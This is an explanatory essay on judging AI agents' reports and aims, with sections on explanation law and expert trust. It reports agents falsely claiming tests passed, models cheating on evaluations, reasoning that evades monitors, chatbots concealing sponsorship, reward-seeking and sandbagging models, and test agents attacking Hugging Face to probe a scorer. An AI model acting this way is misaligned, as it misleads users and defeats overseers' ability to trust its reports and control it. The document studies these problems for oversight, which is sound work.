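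A typical session contained 59 actions, and a typical report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the session's actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave each report to a language model and had the model list the kinds of action behind the report. The lists scored about 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match with the log.

A report that covered everything would be as long as the log, so leaving things out isn't a fault in itself. But how much a report left out barely predicted whether the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. In sessions where that happened, reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

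The reports also tended to resemble the plan when the work had departed from it. To measure this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich took the share of a report's steps that appear in the same order in the plan and subtracted the share that appear in the same order in the log. A positive result means the report is closer to the plan than to the work. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only reads and edits. Its report mentions an edit and a test. Both steps appear in that order in the plan, but only the edit appears in the log, so the result is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

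The median across sessions was zero, so reports didn't generally fit the plan better than the log. The number rose as the work departed further from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. Part of this rise follows from the definition, because a log that contains every planned step in order must fit any report at least as well as the plan does. But the definition doesn't guarantee a positive number when agents abandon their plans, and the number was usually positive in the sessions that departed furthest.

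Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich have no reliable figure for how many claims were false. They used a language model to check claims against the logs, but its verdicts matched a human reader's only 56% of the time, and its errors mostly favoured the agent. The cases they checked by hand are more informative. In one, the agent reported that all tests had passed, although the log showed that it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, the agent reported that it had uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload.

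The agent may not have meant to deceive anyone in these cases. A language model writes the report the same way it writes the code, and "all tests pass" is a very common way to end such a message. The report can contain mistakes, like the rest of the agent's work.

Direct questions can fail as well. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, looked for rule-breaking by AI models in its computer-security tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each of five models attempted it in between 7.8% and 14.1% of its 475 runs. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models didn't consistently acknowledge this when asked afterwards, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but described it as allowed, and may have misunderstood the rules. Asking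 an agent whether it searched the internet for the solution is therefore better than asking whether it cheated, since the answer to the first question doesn't depend on how the agent interprets the rules.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A model's written reasoning is more likely to reveal a hint when the model can't use the hint without writing something down. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested this on 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Some hints gave a wrong answer outright. Others encoded it in a problem, such as arithmetic whose result picked out one of the options.

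With the simple hints, GPT-5.5 silently gave the hinted answer 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same option without a hint. With the complex hints, the difference was only 5 points. Most of the other models also rarely followed complex hints silently. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed them, but its reasoning almost always disclosed that it had done so.

Dhoot and colleagues couldn't tell whether this result arose because the models were unable to work out the complex hints without writing, or because they were less willing to follow a hint once they had spelled it out. If they were unable, the result is reassuring only until models can work out such hints without writing, and that ability already varies between models. Most of the 11 models needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 did almost as well without them.

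Newer models can do much more without written steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's latest tests, earlier models working this way could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong contest student at most about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take the student about 40 minutes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning partly to ordinary progress. A model that predicts text better also tends to solve more problems this way, and some changes to a model's internal design have the same effect. Visible reasoning can therefore decline even if no one wants models to hide it. OpenAI expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

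Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let AISI's researchers oversee models are weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, that the model's written reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

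A model may write out its reasoning even when it could solve the problem without doing so. Dhoot and colleagues found that models often worked through a hint in writing when they could have used it without writing anything. They suspect that training encourages this habit. If so, different training could remove it.

They saw something like this in OLMo 3, a model whose developers published versions from several stages of its training. After an early stage, the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning, noted that the hint disagreed, and openly switched to the hinted answer. After the next stage, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own, much as people did with the swapped photographs.

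Training can also make a model's reasoning more revealing. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This stage improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become less revealing. The result shows that the decline is at least partly reversible, though the models were prepared for research.

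For now, the presence of something suspicious in a model's reasoning is better evidence than its absence. AISI saw cases in which a model's reasoning included the question of whether an action would be cheating, and the model then went ahead. Such a passage is important evidence, but finding nothing suspicious is less informative than it would be with an older model that needed to write more down.

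### Testing the answer

A judge can compare the agent's account with a record that the agent didn't write. The broker's client can use statements from the bank that holds his investments, and the software agent's owner can use the log. She doesn't have to read all 59 entries. If the agent reports that all tests passed, she can look for the entry where it ran them and check the result. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that software could do this automatically by flagging any claimed outcome that no logged action verified.

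Logs are less useful for checking an agent's reasons, since a list of holdings doesn't show whether the broker bought a fund for its prospects or for the commission.

Asking for reasons beforehand makes it harder to fit them to the result. If the broker explains in January what would make her sell a fund, the client can compare that with what she does in June. Similarly, if the people in the photograph experiment had written down their reasons before the swap, anyone could have seen that the reasons didn't match the face they were defending.

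A departure from the plan isn't proof of a fault, however, so the judge should treat it as a reason to ask another question. The programming agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps on average, perhaps often because they had learned something along the way. Developers were no more likely to change the code an agent wrote when the agent had strayed further from its plan.

She can also change the supposed reason and see whether the behaviour changes. For example, if she mentioned her doctor's opinion to a language model, she can ask the same question in a new conversation without mentioning it. She needs to repeat both versions several times, because a model's answers can vary even when the question is the same. If the answer regularly changes when she leaves out the doctor's opinion, that opinion made a difference, regardless of the model's written reasoning.

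The client can do something similar by paying the broker a flat fee, so that no fund earns her more than another. If she then starts choosing different funds in similar conditions, the commissions had probably influenced her, even if she sincerely denied it. If her choices stay the same, he can't yet rule out the commissions, because a fund's prospects and its commission may each have been enough to make her buy it. To find out, he would need to see whether she buys a fund that has poor prospects but pays a high commission.

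## Testing what the agent is aiming at

A fund with poor prospects and a high commission is a useful test, because a loyal broker would avoid it and a commission-hunting one would probably buy it. Suppose a commission-hunter would buy such a fund 80% of the time, and a loyal broker 5% of the time, through bad judgement. A client who initially sees a 10% chance that his broker hunts commissions should raise that to 64% if he sees her buy the fund, and lower it to 2.3% if he sees her turn it down. In the earlier example, 300 honest trades lowered the same 10% suspicion only to 7.6%.

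The client doesn't have to ask the broker anything, so it doesn't matter whether she is honest or understands her own motives. But he has to guess what other aim she might have, and find a case where she would act differently if she were pursuing it. She also mustn't recognise the case as a test. Researchers have built such cases for AI models. They can run each one hundreds of times, and change a model's instructions or even its beliefs between runs.

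### The sponsored flight

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, asked 23 language models to recommend flights for a booking company. The company's standing instructions, which a user wouldn't normally see, suggested favouring airlines that paid it a commission. Each model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Wu and colleagues picked the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a preference for a particular airline couldn't explain the results.

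Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it in 64% of trials with users who seemed well off and 49% with users who seemed poor. The leading companies have since released newer models, whose rates may differ.

These results don't show that the models were seeking revenue from the airlines. The company had asked them to favour the sponsors, much as an employer might ask a broker to push the firm's own funds. A model that only follows such requests could produce the same rates as one that seeks revenue.

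Changing the commission helps to distinguish an agent that pursues revenue from one that follows a company's cue to promote a product. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% hardly affected its recommendations. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased how often it recommended the sponsored flight by 78 to 80 percentage points. An agent pursuing revenue should have responded to the commission. This model behaved more like one that follows the company's cue as long as the user can afford the product.

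Changing the instructions gave less consistent results. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, though they often didn't stop entirely. For unclear reasons, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more, often over 90% of the time.

Wu and colleagues tested whether models disclose sponsorship by having users ask to book a flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes mentioned a sponsored alternative. When they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and concealed the price 21% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, so someone who checked the replies only for accuracy would have missed the conflict of interest. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight as the better one, but it left out the sponsorship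 in at least 95% of the replies that mentioned one.

Users in financial trouble fared worst. Maier and colleagues told models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest rates, and then had a user describe money problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted such a loan in all 200 trials. Ten models whose weights anyone can download did so in 958 of 1,000 trials.

Maier and colleagues also tried adding a short request to the user's message in the flight experiment:

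| What the user added | Sponsored flight recommended, ten downloadable models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

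The request containing the table also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction worked nearly as well alone, although the paper's title credits the table. A general appeal for loyalty worked worst. Like the client's "no coal" instruction, the remedy works only when the user knows what she wants and can say so beforehand, which someone desperate for money may not be able to do.

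Maier and colleagues had three language models classify the same 1,000 replies, and the share of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the model. After the request for a table, it was between 1% and 2% with all three.

Companies' documented practice is more cautious than what these experiments tested. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), AI assistants mostly show advertisements as separate, clearly labelled units, and ChatGPT may place them below its responses. The experiments therefore show how models respond to a hint to favour sponsors, but they aren't evidence that any company gives one. A user would find it hard to tell whether a company does, because she can't switch the sponsorship off and compare the answers. Asking twice may not help either. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) reports that chatbots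 can recommend different products when someone repeats the same request.

A sponsor can also influence the conversation before the assistant makes a recommendation. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) considers a shopping assistant that chooses which questions to ask. Suppose it asks about battery life, where the sponsor's laptop excels, but not about weight, which matters more to the user. She answers truthfully, and the assistant recommends the laptop that best fits her answers. The assistant would pass a test that checked only whether its recommendation followed from the conversation. The paper's simulated tests include cases where the sponsored product is the best one. Any such test needs these cases, because a loyal assistant would also recommend the sponsored product in them.

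### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A commission gives an agent a fairly obvious aim that can conflict with the client's interests. AI models may have a less obvious one because of how companies train them. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task, an automatic *grader* scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that tries to do what users want and a model that tries to get high scores will behave alike whenever the grader rewards what users want.

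Stating the grader's wishes in the prompt is a poor way to tell whether a model is loyal to users or seeking reward, because the model may disbelieve the statement or suspect a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model that decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. Its answer looked loyal even though its reasoning was about reward.

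Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed the model's beliefs by further training instead:

1. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents about a world in which the grader prefers one harmless style of writing code and users prefer another. The documents never described an AI acting on these preferences, so the model couldn't simply copy one.
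2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used a given style.

The measure is then

gap = rate of using the style when the grader prefers it and users don't − rate when users prefer it and the grader doesn't

If the first copy uses the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. For many comparisons, Højmark and colleagues based the gap on odds instead, because a rate already close to 100% has little room to rise. Measured this way, a rise from 50% to 60% counts about as much as a rise from 90% to 93%.

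The documents have to describe two parties whose preferences conflict. In early trials they described only one party's wishes, and the models drew conclusions about what the others wanted. One model, which Højmark and colleagues had trained to please OpenAI's leaders, read that European law favoured a certain style. It concluded that the leaders must want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. A shift towards the grader's preference could likewise come from a model that serves users and assumes they agree with the grader, unless the model has read that they disagree.

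Højmark and colleagues then checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

They applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one training run. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest, but could finish the job only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the job while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other had learned the reverse:

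| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke the promise less often in the last column, where OpenAI's leaders want the job done. A model that served those leaders would have broken it more often there. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in the model's thinking, so the gap between the copies is better evidence than either rate alone.

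Over 14 sets of programming tasks, the versions sided more with the grader as training went on, while their choices between other parties changed comparatively little. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points.

The o3 versions had not gone through safety training, so the results don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The results also come mainly from programming, where graders are common and models may have learned to look for them. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat pleasing the grader as a matter of degree that depends on the kind of situation. A model that does it when programming might not do it at all when someone asks about a rash.

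An AI model's aims are easier to test than a person's, but only for someone who can train the model. They can give copies of the model different beliefs about its incentives and compare what the copies do. The same test can't be run on a broker, because nobody can copy her and give each copy a different belief about her commission.

### Searching for an unknown aim

The flight and grader experiments both began with a suspicion, but an auditor may have to find out what a model is aiming at without knowing what to look for. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic staged such a search in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

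Researchers trained a model on documents describing systematic errors in the programs that rate AI answers during training. One supposed error was giving higher ratings to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the errors, and it also exploited others it had only read about. Its hidden aim was to do whatever it believed the rating programs would score highly.

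Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the aim. Between them, they searched the training data, examined the model's internal features and used prompts designed to reveal the aim. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, as an ordinary user can, and didn't find the aim.

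One team's failure doesn't show that messages alone are never enough. The teams with the training data also had an unusual advantage, because the data included documents describing the errors the model had learned to exploit. This was like investigating a broker and finding a memo in her files headed "how to earn more from clients". If a model picked up an aim by accident, its training data might contain nothing so explicit.

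*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a later game that was harder for the investigators. One team prepared five models, some of which hid an ability by deliberately doing badly on tests, and another team couldn't reliably tell which ones. Training a model briefly on a correct demonstration brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding an ability.

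### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

After a real incident, investigators can't choose the situation, so they have to look for moments when the agent's possible motives would have led to different acts.

In July 2026, about 700 of the AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI first said the agents wanted the solutions to the tasks, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the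 test's scorer worked.

The best evidence is that the agents already had a way to produce the required answers. They had found it within hours of starting to communicate, days before the attack. If they had wanted only the answers, they could have stopped there. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got each answer and fail them for cheating, so an agent that wanted to pass would still have had a reason to find out about the scorer. In fact, the answers they had would have earned full marks.

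The agents' written reasoning points the same way, though less clearly. METR had AI models read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and label every motive they expressed:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

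Nearly all the agents expressed both of the first two motives, so these counts hardly distinguish between them. The AI analysts also picked out a main motive for each agent, which concerned the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. METR warns that the two were often hard to tell apart, because an agent could want other agents' records for what they revealed about scoring.

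METR didn't have time to check these labels in detail. The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an analyst did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced a model, as the hint experiments showed.

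A direct test would have been to tell fresh copies of the model that the scorer checked only the answers. If they then submitted their answers and left Hugging Face alone, the fear of failing would probably have been the motive. But the investigators couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn it after the attack.

There is good evidence that the agents wanted more than the answers, but weaker evidence about how many agents had each aim. Wanting to pass their own tests also doesn't fully explain their behaviour, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Several of these already expected to fail, so they may have thought they had little to lose, but their reasoning also mentioned fairness and helping their peers. A judge who assumed that each agent cared only about its own score would not have expected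 them to cooperate as they did.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR (2025) had already found that AI systems sometimes cheat even when they know it goes against users' intentions. But the agents mostly tried to conceal their cheating from the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, writes in his summary of the report that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Taking much comfort from this would be risky, because the agents believed they had to get past the scorer to pass, and they might also try to deceive a person in that position.

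The Decoder reported that METR had called for investigations into how training produces the motives behind such incidents. METR's agreement with OpenAI, however, did not cover that question. Without an answer, it is hard to tell which other models might have the same motives.

### Whether a pattern of choices is enough

In these tests, an agent's *aim* is whatever its choices continue to promote when the situation changes. For many purposes, this is all the judge needs to know. For example, a traveller who knows that an assistant picks the sponsored flight half the time can decide to look elsewhere without knowing whether the assistant is obedient, greedy or has no motives at all.

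However, a pattern may fit more than one aim. Højmark and colleagues mention a program that learned to run to the right through the levels of a video game instead of collecting a coin, as intended. In training, the coin had always been at the right-hand end, so running right and seeking the coin looked the same. Moving the coin revealed the difference. But a program that runs past the coin might be aiming to go right or to reach the wall at the end of the level, and distinguishing these aims requires another test with the wall somewhere else. A test can distinguish only between aims that its designer thought of or separated by luck.

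Some differences may not appear until it is too late to act on them. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself. Both follow the grader's wishes while the grader has power over them. Once that power ends, the second has no further reason to comply, much like the merchant Trifonov after the officer's posting ended.

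Even a pattern that has held in a hundred trials may not hold for a slightly different request. In Maier and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o promoted a sponsored study service in only 4 of 100 trials when a user wanted help with a mathematics problem, but it promoted a payday loan in every trial with a user who was short of money. Someone who had seen only the mathematics trials might have concluded that it put users before sponsors.

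Both results would fit an aim of promoting a sponsor whenever its product seems relevant, since GPT-4o could solve the mathematics problem itself but couldn't lend anyone money. A judge can use this explanation to predict what the model will do in untried cases, which makes it more useful to her than the two rates. She could test it with a user who is short of money and asks for help drawing up a budget to avoid borrowing. If GPT-4o still recommends the loan, the guess that it promotes only what seems relevant was too generous.

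## Relying on people who can see more

Anyone can try the budget question on GPT-4o in a few minutes, but hardly anyone outside the company can retrain a model to hold different beliefs about its grader. A patient whose hospital uses a diagnostic program usually can't test it at all. People in these positions depend on others with more access or knowledge, so they have to judge those people instead of the system.

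Von Eschenbach accepts this. The tools that explain neural networks are themselves hard to understand, so he expects most people to take an expert's word, and he says they are then trusting the expert. He therefore proposes judging the *socio-technical system*, the whole arrangement of people, institutions and devices behind a decision. For a program that diagnoses cancer, this includes the doctor the patient trusts, the technician the doctor trusts, the hospital's administrators, the insurer and the designers. Because the program never decides alone, he thinks a hospital may use it even when lives are at stake, provided the whole arrangement deserves trust.

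He thinks the arrangement works because the parties share a goal, in this case treating disease as efficiently and effectively as possible. This is optimistic, because an insurer and a patient can both want efficient treatment and still disagree about whether an expensive scan is worth the money. If the insurer set the level of risk at which the program recommends a scan, an honest doctor may give the patient advice that serves the insurer. Her loyalty protects the patient only if she knows who set the level and is free to ignore it.

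Each person can also misjudge the next, and the technician can misjudge the program. If the patient, the doctor and the technician each have a 90% chance of judging correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.9³, or about 73%.

### Four ways to judge a device from outside

Dahl (2018), in *Appraising Black-Boxed Technology*, describes four kinds of reason for accepting a device's answers without inspecting it. The devices in question are search engines and assistants that answer questions directly. Suppose a woman asks her phone when a museum opens on Sunday:

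- **Individual understanding.** She may know one key detail, such as that the phone took the answer from the museum's own website.
- **Expert testimony.** A librarian who studies search engines may tell her that this one is good at opening hours.
- **Testing through experience.** She can go to the museum and see, and keep count over many such questions.
- **Social vetting.** She can find out what a group of people, preferably experts, concluded after pooling their own tests.

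Von Eschenbach doubts that the key detail will help much with deep neural networks. A network that predicts schizophrenia from medical records, for example, has no source comparable to the museum website. He also objects that vetting gives people reasons to trust the group, and that they could follow its recommendation while remaining sceptical about the device.

For someone deciding whether to use the device, that distinction hardly matters. If the group is competent and honest, its verdict is evidence about the device. What the group tested matters more. Ten thousand travellers who each check a booking assistant's prices won't learn whether it favours sponsors. But if they compare results, they may notice a pattern in who gets the expensive flights, which none could have seen alone.

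### Who checks the expert

A patient who relies on a doctor still needs insight into the doctor's competence and motives, and the doctor needs the same insight into the technician's. This insight is easier to get for people than for networks, partly because a doctor who deceives her patients can lose her licence. But someone also has to judge whoever checks the doctor.

*Who Checks the Fact Checkers* distinguishes experts' trust in each other's findings from non-experts' trust in experts. The second kind depends on intermediaries who pass the findings on, and the paper favours having many who dispute each other's claims. An outsider who can't follow the experts' reasoning can at least see whether rivals with a motive to find fault have found any.

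Rivalry helps most when somebody has found a fault. An expert may need months to discover that a loan program marks down applicants from one postcode. Once she has published this, an applicant with access to the lender's online quotation form can check it by changing the postcode. He has no similar way to check a report that nothing is wrong. The value of that report depends on how hard the experts looked and whether they looked separately. If two auditors each miss a certain fault 30% of the time and work independently, they will both miss it 9% of the time. If they both copy the developer's description of the training data, and the fault lies there, the second auditor may add nothing.

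So the regress can stop at a claim the judge can check herself, or at a dispute she can watch. Often neither is available, and she has to settle for evidence about the expert's record and incentives.

### The break that Koskinen sees

Scientists have long depended on colleagues whose work they can't check. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that opaque AI doesn't fit this arrangement. Research teams produce results that no member could vouch for alone, so members must trust each other to be honest and careful, with the kind of trust that can be betrayed. Training and peer review reduce the trust needed, but scientists must also trust the reviewers.

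A scientist may use an instrument she doesn't understand as long as somebody understands it and answers for it. Koskinen thinks nobody can fill this role for a deep neural network, because no human could know everything that matters about how it reaches its results. The lack of such a person is most serious when an instrument has value judgements built in. A program that sorts images of cells into healthy and diseased has to classify borderline images one way or the other, which means risking one kind of mistake to avoid another. If a person had drawn the line, colleagues could ask her why.

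Koskinen gives an example of how strangely such programs can fail. Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, colourful printed patch that made image classifiers report a toaster whatever else was in the photograph. It isn't entirely clear why the patch works. A scientist would probably notice if her program called a seagull a toaster, but she might miss an equally serious mistake that looked more plausible. Koskinen grants that the tests Durán and Formanek recommend describe well how scientists come to rely on opaque programs. But she objects that this leaves scientists relying on something that can't take responsibility, and that nobody behind it can take full responsibility either.

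In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) replies that scientists can often use readable programs instead. For opaque ones, he says taking responsibility might mean either fully understanding how a system works inside, or designing, monitoring and controlling it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Koskinen's argument requires full understanding, which Peters thinks is far too much to ask. A parent is usually liable for the damage his three-year-old does, even though he doesn't fully understand why the child does things. No scientist fully understands her own thinking either, so by this standard not even she could answer for her work. Peters adds that Koskinen's view gives developers an excuse for not answering for their products.

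The example of the child shows that people can be responsible for something they don't understand, but not that others may rely on it. The neighbours can sue the father because he is liable for his son, but his liability is no reason to let the boy look after their baby.

Koskinen replied in 2024, and Peters quotes her reply. She said that researchers must be able to describe, on request, the basis of the classifications they used and explain the criteria for individual ones. In her view, developers may be morally or even legally responsible for an opaque tool, but they can't take *informed* responsibility for choices that nobody can describe. She also denied that explanatory software solves this problem, because it doesn't let other researchers check whether the choices were acceptable.

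Peters responded with the case of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. When colleagues ask her to justify this, she points to amyloid plaques in one region, her training on thousands of scans, and her record of accuracy. Software can supply a similar justification for a program by highlighting the same region and reporting how developers trained the program and how accurate it is. Developers can check the highlighting by masking that region and seeing whether performance drops. Some doubt remains about what led to the program's diagnosis, as it does about the neuroradiologist's, so Peters suggests that trust in science should come in degrees. He also denies having said that reliability is enough, and says the developers' explanations must also be understandable and sufficiently faithful.

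Peters seems right about the plaques, because the neuroradiologist's colleagues can see them on the scan. After that, it hardly matters what went on in her head or in the program. Koskinen's worry is stronger when a program highlights tissue in which no doctor can see anything unusual, or when, as with Deep Patient, nobody can say what its predictions are based on. Colleagues then have only the program's record and the developers' word that they tested it properly. That might be enough reason to use the program, but colleagues still wouldn't know how it treats borderline cases, or whether they would have drawn the line in the same place.

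### When a willing expert can't explain

An expert who understands a system may still fail to explain it to someone else. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) show this in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* with a mathematical model in which both parties are honest, want the explanation to succeed and communicate perfectly.

The explainer knows a number of concepts, one of which is new to the listener. To explain it, he has to find a concept that she already has and connect the new one to it. He doesn't know which concepts she has, so he tries his own one at a time. If all his concepts connect to each other, then

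average number of tries = explainer's concepts ÷ (shared concepts + 1)

Truong and colleagues mention an engineer who has to explain a *random forest*, a program that combines the verdicts of many simple decision trees, to a doctor. She would understand at once if he compared it to seeking second opinions, but he may not think of that. Suppose he has ten concepts, including the random forest. If the doctor shares only one of the other nine, he needs five tries on average to find it. If she shares four, he needs two on average to find one of them. An engineer with 100 concepts, four of them shared, would need 20, so greater expertise makes explaining slower unless the number of shared concepts grows with it.

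Each failed try also suggests that the two share fewer concepts than they had hoped. Suppose the doctor thinks it equally likely that they share three of the nine concepts or none. She should give the engineer's first try a 17% chance of working, the second 15% and the third 13%. If understanding the program is worth 30 minutes of her time and each try takes four minutes, she should stop him after two failures, because the expected benefit of a third try is slightly less than four minutes. If they do share three concepts, he will still fail twice in a row about 42% of the time, and she will rationally give up even though a later try could have worked.

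If she had been certain that they shared three concepts, each failure would have left fewer places to look, and the chance of success would have risen from 33% to 38% and then 43%. Truong and colleagues likewise find that confidence about the common ground makes explanations last longer.

The engineer in this model never asks the doctor what she knows, though a single question about how she handles a difficult diagnosis might save him most of the tries. Other assumptions in the model make his task easier than it would be in practice, because real concepts don't all connect to each other and real listeners may reject a long explanation.

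Truong and colleagues conclude that people may always have to trust complex AI systems without an explanation, and they recommend that developers build verifiable records of reliability in particular fields. But a patient who can't follow the engineer may be able to follow the doctor, since the doctor probably has more in common with both the patient and the engineer than those two have with each other. Intermediaries therefore partly solve the search problem, which counts in favour of von Eschenbach's arrangement. Truong and colleagues also write that machines have no incentive to withhold information, but the booking assistants that didn't disclose sponsorship behaved as though they had one.

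### A phone contract for ten euros a month

Outsiders often need an explanation from someone who would rather not give one. According to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she wasn't creditworthy. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached this result. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and argued that trade secrets excused it from saying more.

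An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had told CK too little. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, thought the company had done enough and declined to act. The company's information also showed clear signs of being wrong, since it showed her to have very good credit.

CK went to another court in Vienna, which appointed an expert. The expert thought the company should give her the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought it should give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

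The Viennese court asked the CJEU what EU law required. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. The CJEU held that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* adds that the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company might instead tell CK how far different data would have changed her result.

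The word "actually" is important because the right is meant to let people contest the decision. CK could have spent months disputing the equal weights without addressing the real reason she was refused.

A company that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025* describes these proceedings as in camera, or private. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the expert's list of scores. Austrian law excluded access to trade secrets as a general rule, but a national law can't decide the matter in advance this way.

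CK may therefore end up relying on an official who has seen the formula and assures her that the explanation matches it. She would still be depending on someone else, but the official can demand documents and has no stake in the company's sales. The judges in Eric Loomis's case, by comparison, ruled on COMPAS without knowing how it worked.

### The AI Act's right and its start date

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess credit. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and she must consider those effects harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. She has this right even if a human made the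 final decision, which would often rule out the GDPR right.

It is unclear when people can start using the right in Article 86, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending regulation entered into force that postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems, including credit assessment, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The new date for these systems is 2 December 2027, and according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* it applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date appears unchanged. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and a company could argue that the right doesn't cover any systems until those rules take effect.

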